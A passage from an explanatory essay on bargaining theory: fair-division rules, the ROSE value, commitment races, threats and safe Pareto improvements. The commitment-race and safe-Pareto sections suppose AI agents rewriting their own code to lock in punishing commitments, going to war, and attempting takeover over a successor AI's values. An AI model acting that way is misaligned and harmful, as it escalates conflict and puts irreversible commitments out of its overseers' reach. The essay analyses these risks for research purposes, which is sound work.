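| 0.5 | (10, 11) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | (10.89, 11.89) | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | (10.99, 11.99) | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0 | (11, 12) | 0 | 1 |

Yudkowsky's (10, 11) corresponds to a penalty of half a point per point. As the penalty shrinks, the outcome approaches Armstrong's. Each player also does better by lowering its own penalty if the opponent's claim is fixed. One reader concluded that sufficiently intelligent agents who could read each other's code would end up with penalties close to zero. He called punishing unfairness the "training wheels" of cooperation.

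The right penalty depends on how spiteful the opponent might be. In every row, Bob's loss is k times Alice's. A penalty of k = 0.01 deters a pirate, who would give up nothing to hurt Alice, but not an opponent who would gladly give up 0.02 points to make her lose one.

Armstrong also conceded that, since (11, 12) is below the Pareto boundary, the players can still negotiate over how to improve on it, and that either could use blackmail in that negotiation. Yudkowsky's deal leaves even more to negotiate over.

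### Garrabrant's fair sets

Yudkowsky's descending lists may fail to meet if one player has a badly skewed idea of fairness. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, found a condition that guarantees some overlap. In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant defines a player's fair set as the outcomes where that player doesn't feel exploited. It can include outcomes where the player exploits someone else.

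The condition requires that, whatever the others do, each player has at least one response that leaves it unexploited. Any mixture of two such responses must also leave it unexploited. If the others' behaviour changes slightly, every response that now leaves the player unexploited must be close to one that did before. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which Nash used to prove that his equilibria exist, then guarantees at least one combination of strategies in which every player's response to the others leaves it unexploited. This combination belongs to every fair set. The players choose an outcome from the overlap of these sets such that no other outcome in the overlap is better for one player without being worse for another.

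Garrabrant's examples use a prisoner's dilemma where the first player cooperates with probability p and the second with probability q. The first player's payoff is 2q − p and the second's is 2p − q, so both get 1 if they always cooperate and 0 if they never do. If each player feels exploited only when the other gets more, then neither feels exploited when p equals q, and the best of these outcomes is full cooperation.

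The second example is the one where each player claims 1.1 and allows the other 0.8, which means cooperating 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. The penalty is 0.1 for each unit that a player falls short of its claim. The players are in the same position, so at the best outcome they get the same payoff u:

u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u)

This simplifies to 0.9u = 0.69, so u is about 0.77 and each player cooperates about 77% of the time. Without the penalty, each would get 0.8, so the disagreement itself causes nearly all of the loss compared with full cooperation.

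In behavioural terms, each player will cooperate with a probability of at most about 0.33 plus 0.57 times the other's. A player may therefore cooperate a third of the time with someone who never does, which gives it an expected payoff of −0.33 and the other player 0.66. Yudkowsky's original definition excluded this outcome because it let an agent fall below the no-deal payoff only if the opponent did too. Garrabrant's condition guarantees that the fair sets overlap, but not that they are sensible.

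The method can also leave the outcome undecided. If the second player always cooperates and considers that fair, all of the first player's choices are in the overlap, and none is better for both players than another. *Cooperative Oracles* describes a similar problem, caused by a third player who has no moves and wants the other two to do badly. Anything that helps those two hurts the third, so even mutual defection can't be improved on without hurting someone. The later posts in the series refine the idea of a best outcome to deal with such players.

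### The ROSE value

Garrabrant's players still bring their own ideas of fairness, and his work doesn't define a fair point for them. In 2022 Diffractor, a LessWrong writer who had continued the work on cooperative oracles, tried to define one. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai had earlier proposed a candidate, the cooperative-competitive value, for games where players can pay each other. The players equally split what they gain by cooperating, compared with the outcome of a contest where each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's.

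Diffractor explains in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that this rewards players for inventing threats. If Alice acquires an option that she doesn't care about but that Bob would pay $1,000 to avoid, she can demand $500 for not using it. Diffractor first considered starting from an outcome where each player does what is best for itself, given what the other does, so neither acts just to hurt the other. But a game can have many such outcomes, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose between them.

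The ROSE value (short for random-order surplus extraction) is a more definite answer. In the simplest case, only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him. Suppose Bob's favourite action is worth $41 to him. Alice offers to leave him with $41.01 if he instead takes the action with the highest total value, and she keeps the rest of the gain. Bob gets nothing extra by bringing a gun he has no wish to fire, because it doesn't make his favourite action worth more to him. When both players can act, each player's ROSE value is the average of their payoffs from two versions of the game, one where Alice moves first and one where Bob does.

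This is hard on people who have already done their work. One reader described a baker who has baked a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, he gets one cent. To cover his costs, he would have to agree on a price with her before buying the ingredients.

Diffractor also derives the ROSE value from Yudkowsky's procedure. Each player considers the order of moves that is best for itself, treats what the other would get under that order as the other's fair share, and refuses to let the other have more. This leaves both players with a poor outcome. They then move up to the Pareto boundary and split the improvement equally. If Alice values a widget at $5 and Bob values it at $13, each claims the whole $8 gain, so at first there is no sale. Splitting the gain equally gives a price of $9.

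Two agents who both adopt the ROSE value would therefore waste nothing. But they have to know each other's preferences to calculate it, so Armstrong's result about lying still applies.

Diffractor acknowledges other limits of the ROSE value. When players can't pay each other, some bargaining games have several ROSE points, and the players may disagree about which to choose. Diffractor tentatively suggests that they bargain again over the choice, and repeat this until only tiny amounts are at stake. A reader objected that one obstinate player could still threaten to wreck the whole deal over a tiny amount.

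It isn't clear how to extend Yudkowsky's procedure to more than two players, so Diffractor was unsure what should happen if a larger group disagreed about which point to choose. Diffractor defined the ROSE value for any number of players who can pay each other, but couldn't prove that every game without such payments has a corresponding solution.

The ROSE value also resists only some threats. If Alice has a button that lowers Bob's payoff by the same amount whatever he does, she gains nothing from it. But if she can lower his payoff only for the options he prefers, and not for those that suit her, he does better by giving in, so the threat works. The threat's value to her depends on what she would gain by carrying it out, not on how much it would hurt him. For example, if carrying it out would make her $10 richer and him $100 poorer, he can pay her $10 to drop it. Diffractor later reported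 finding a different solution that provably withstands these conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

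## Does the rule put an end to commitment races?

Under the acceptance rule, the responder's answer depends on how much the proposer demands, not on when the proposer decided on it. Yudkowsky concludes that sensible agents gain nothing by committing early. He made this argument in reply to *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 post by Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI risk researcher.

Kokotajlo's post is about agents he calls consequentialists, in a narrower sense than usual. They choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore history, including whether someone set up their present options to exploit them. This makes them bullies, who will threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards, who give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect.

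In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both are consequentialists, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can then only swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

An agent moves first if it commits before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. An agent that thinks for longer may discover a commitment it then has to adapt to, so it has a reason to commit before it has thought things through. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war. In the example of Alice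 and Bob dividing $10, these two solutions differed by only $1.67.

Kokotajlo answered the objection that no advanced AI would be so foolish by arguing that agents face pressure to commit early, before they are wise. He also thought that AIs could bind themselves more firmly than people can, by altering their own code. He wasn't certain the problem was big, but by September 2020 he considered it one of the most important things to think about.

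### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that commitment races happen only between agents who act like idiots when they meet an opponent that seems committed. Suppose a responder in the $10 ultimatum game threatens to refuse anything below $6. Yudkowsky, as the proposer, would offer $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the responder would get slightly less on average than the $5 that Yudkowsky thinks is fair. Committing earlier wouldn't help the responder, because Yudkowsky would do the same no matter when the responder committed.

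Kokotajlo agreed. An agent that follows this rule isn't a consequentialist in his sense, since it sometimes gives up $4 and gets nothing in return. But he wasn't confident that people would build AIs like this. Experts asked to define rationality tend to cite causal decision theory or making the best response to one's opponent. An AI might pick up these ideas early and get caught in a commitment race before it could adopt something better.

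He later added that bullying benefits the bully when most other agents are cowards, but mainly starts fights when most of them have defences against exploitation. He expected AIs to handle such conflicts better than people do, though he still treated the problem as one of his top priorities.

### Threats and the game of Chicken

Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, extends the rule to threats. His version of Chicken has these payoffs, with Alice's first:

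| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| Alice goes straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

Samin takes the fair deal to be a coin toss to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. Suppose Bob instead commits to going straight. If Alice swerves with probability p, his commitment doesn't pay as long as

5p − 100(1 − p) < 2

This gives p < 102/105, or about 97.1%. If Alice swerves 97% of the time, Bob can expect 1.85, less than the 2 he would have got from the coin toss. Alice can expect −3.97, which is far better than the −100 she would get by never swerving, but worse than the −1 she would get by always swerving.

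Yudkowsky's 2013 definition of rational bargaining rules out always paying a blackmailer, but it allows a victim to pay with a low enough probability. Suppose a blackmailer demands $100 and would have to spend $50 to carry out the threat. If the victim pays just under a third of the time, the blackmailer loses slightly on average by making the threat. Both sides then average less than the no-deal payoff, as the definition requires. But if the threat would cost the victim $1,000, the victim loses about $700 on average under this policy, compared with $100 by always paying.

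Samin's solution to Chicken is more lenient than the 2013 definition. Bob gets 1.85, which is less than his fair payoff but more than the 0 that each driver gets if both swerve. Alice gets −3.97, which is worse than if both swerve. Bob also does better, and Alice worse, than in the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, which gives each driver about −0.05. To leave Bob no better off than if both had swerved, Alice would have to swerve less than 95.2% of the time.

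The rule also requires Alice to recognise a threat. A reader of Samin's post warned that someone who ignored every "threat" would soon stop paying the mortgage and lose the house. Samin agreed that a lender who repossesses a house out of self-interest isn't making a threat.

### Opponents who don't adapt

An opponent who foresees Alice's policy has no reason to demand $6. But the opponent may have committed to $6 without looking at her policy, because agents known to adapt get pushed around. Alice committed to her policy for the same reason. Each made its commitment hoping that the other would see it and make a compatible demand.

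Making the commitments conditional doesn't clearly solve this. Two AIs could each demand 60% of a resource but promise to back down if the other turned out to have made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that each might then worry that the other would exploit the promise by demanding more, and so might keep its commitment unconditional.

In reply to a similar objection, Kokotajlo said that exploitation means the exploiter benefits. An agent who never rewards threats can't be exploited through them, though it can still get hurt. Whether such a policy leaves the agent better off depends on how many opponents adapt to it. Suppose every opponent would demand $6 from a responder who always gives in, leaving the responder with $4. Under the acceptance rule, an opponent who adapts will offer $5, so the responder gains $1. One who doesn't adapt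 will still demand $6, and the responder will average about $3.33, a loss of 67 cents. On average, the responder therefore does better with the rule if more than 40% of opponents adapt.

The more destructive the conflict, the larger the share of opponents who have to adapt. In Samin's game of Chicken, about half must adapt before Alice does better by following the rule than by always swerving. If she lost 1,000 in a crash instead of 100, about 91% would have to adapt.

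There are reasons to expect most opponents to adapt. Potential victims can cooperate against those who threaten them, and carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too. One critic of Yudkowsky's reply conceded that probably only an agent with extreme values and little to lose would want to make such a commitment, but added that a misaligned AI might be one.

### Punishing an idea of fairness

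An opponent could also turn Yudkowsky's method against Alice's idea of fairness. Suppose Alice thinks an even split of $10 is fair and Bob thinks he should get $6. Bob could inspect her policy and refuse to deal with anyone whose fair point gives him less than $6. If Alice adapts to this, she will change her fair point. One reader raised this objection with Yudkowsky and argued that it was as compelling as his own proposal. An opponent can want to shape Yudkowsky's incentives just as he wants to shape theirs.

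Yudkowsky denied that highly intelligent agents would play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level gets $9. Against an opponent who tried this, he would refuse every offer below $9, and no level of sophistication on the opponent's part would change that. The reader answered that Yudkowsky too would lose money by refusing. The reader also thought that not wanting to reward sophistication was itself an idea of fairness, which other agents might not share. A young AI that believed most others were simulating it and adapting to it would have a reason to be stubborn.

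This disagreement depends on whether advanced agents will converge on the same way of making decisions. Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory, an early logical decision theory, because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents would be stuck with mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. He recommends being just as skeptical that such agents would be stuck in commitment races. But the prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, so mutual cooperation is an obvious outcome to agree on, while many bargaining problems have several outcomes that look fair.

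In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) accepts that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. He explains in the comments that an opponent might not use logical decision theory, and that even one who did might not rely on it alone in a high-stakes negotiation. An agent who expects the other side to concede also has an incentive to ensure its own choice doesn't mirror theirs.

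### Stones and disguises

Samin advises Alice to treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even if its behaviour doesn't seem to depend on hers. One reader objected that if a boulder rolls towards your car, you swerve. Samin also advises never giving in to an opponent whose payoffs are completely unknown, and a driver who applied that to a boulder would crash. But if Alice always swerves for boulders, Bob has an incentive to look like one.

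Samin replied that by a stone he meant a player with fixed behaviour in a game with known payoffs. Alice should swerve for a natural boulder, because doing so doesn't bring more boulders her way, but not for one that somebody created to exploit people who swerve. Another reader argued similarly that when an agent sends a messenger with no power to negotiate, as companies do with some customer service staff, the real opponent is whoever sent the messenger. These answers work if Alice can tell where the stone came from, but Bob will try to hide its origin.

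In April 2025, the post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that superintelligent AIs (ASIs) would avoid commitment races. Each could refuse to simulate the other until it had made its own commitment. Committing first would then give no advantage, so they could take their time and choose demands that were likely to be compatible.

The post also proposed a way to limit the damage if the demands overlapped slightly. Suppose two agents each claim 51% of a pie and allow the other 49%. Each also destroys half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its claim. Each ends up with 47%, the same result as under Yudkowsky's 2013 rule with a penalty of half a point per point.

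The author soon began to doubt the solution, and on 13 April gave it a 75% chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately while deciding what to commit to. On 16 April, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that had turned itself into a stone before learning of the exception. This would save the agent from fighting such stones without encouraging anyone to become one, because an opponent influenced by the exception wouldn't qualify for it. But if other agents adopted the same exception, those that had blindly turned themselves into stones would win after all. The author still thought the scheme might keep a small overlap from escalating into disaster.

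A reader of the post had suggested another defence: refusing a stone's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a stone. If most stones in bargaining were once unfair bargainers, people would learn to suspect all stones and the disguise would stop working. The refusal deters only agents who anticipate it when they decide whether to become stones. The author at first thought this impossible for an agent too simple to simulate its opponent, but then allowed that even a complex mind might decide by simple procedures that others could foresee.

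### The missing decision theory

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, said he had worked on commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to make that reasoning part of a decision theory, even informally. He found it plausible that the solution was for everyone to try to win the race by making the cleverest commitments they could, perhaps with some trading and cooperation.

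Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, and had no way to derive a solution from first principles. Arbital includes a similar admission about the ultimatum game.

People also disagree about whether a good policy justifies the acts it requires. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined two people on an island, one of whom enslaves the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave becomes someone who always ignores threats, and the enslaver stops making them because the change is visible. Then the enslaver forgets, threatens to blow up the island over a coconut, and does so when the slave refuses.

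Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer but irrational to refuse the coconut. Updateless versions of logical decision theory reject that distinction. Someone who accepts the distinction can still adopt the acceptance rule as a useful commitment, but must do so before learning of the opponent's commitment, and so is still in a commitment race.

### Making conflict less costly

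The acceptance rule doesn't prevent conflict, even if it removes any gain from demanding too much. In the $10 example, Alice would claim the $6.67 that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her, and Bob, who thinks she should get $5, would accept just under 75% of the time. If Kokotajlo's two AIs disagreed as much as Alice and Bob, and followed the rule instead of punishing each other heavily, they would still fail to agree about a quarter of the time. If failure meant war, they would go to war that often.

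Safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022, make failure less harmful and don't require the agents to share an idea of fairness. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery for it, with each country's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit programs that can read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both sides get 0.

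Each assistant might insist on the slot its own side prefers. A renegotiation program first works out what would happen under both sides' original strategies. If those strategies clash and both programs propose the same improvement, such as the third slot, they switch to it. Otherwise they keep the original strategies. Neither side has to lower its opening demand or agree about who deserves the better slot.

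The players might still disagree about which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set, and a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by accepting enough fallback outcomes to guarantee both sides a minimum. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff they get anywhere on the Pareto boundary.

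The value of this guarantee depends on how bad failure would be. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries dividing a territory worth 100, where each would lose 50 in a war. The worst outcome for either country on the Pareto boundary is giving up the whole territory and getting 0, so neither ends up with less than 0. In Samin's game of Chicken, the guarantee is −1 instead of −100. In the $10 ultimatum game, it is $0, which is what the players get without a deal anyway.

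A player can safely offer this fallback because it gives the other side no more than they would have got by conceding everything, unless they were already due to get more. The other side therefore gains nothing by causing a breakdown. This is close to Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2013. Macé and colleagues say that his procedure gives the same guarantee if everyone uses it, but that he didn't prove each player would prefer to use it.

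Making failure less harmful could also encourage bolder demands. If each driver lost only 1 in a crash in Samin's game, Alice would have to swerve less than half the time, instead of 97%, to make Bob's commitment unprofitable. In an April 2026 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni therefore considers a condition called participation independence, which requires each agent to make the same demands as it would have made if the other had refused to take part in the safe Pareto improvement.

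The agenda illustrates this with two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share for its own values. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands. If they can't agree, they still fight, but less destructively, because each attempts a takeover without the device.

Another method is the surrogate goal. An agent gives its successor an extra goal that the agent doesn't care about, so that others will threaten this goal instead of something the agent does care about. The successor must be as willing to give in to threats against this goal as to other threats, or the other side will have no reason to switch targets. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to build such goals into agents based on large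 language models.

The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues depends on strong assumptions. The players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code exactly, and submit their programs simultaneously. The proof therefore covers agents that commit without knowing each other's commitments, but not an agent that commits first and announces it. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't need simultaneous moves, but he hasn't fully checked this.

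Each player must also believe that offering a fallback won't make the other bargain harder. Lukas Finnveden found that the published program offers the fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. The agenda's proposed repair is to rework the program so that it withdraws the offer from such an opponent, but DiGiovanni hasn't yet confirmed that this works.

Agents can also make commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements. An AI might rush into a crude commitment that leaves no room for renegotiation, or its developers might forbid it to change its values and so prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. Timing may matter most for surrogate goals, which arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making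 any other bargaining commitments.
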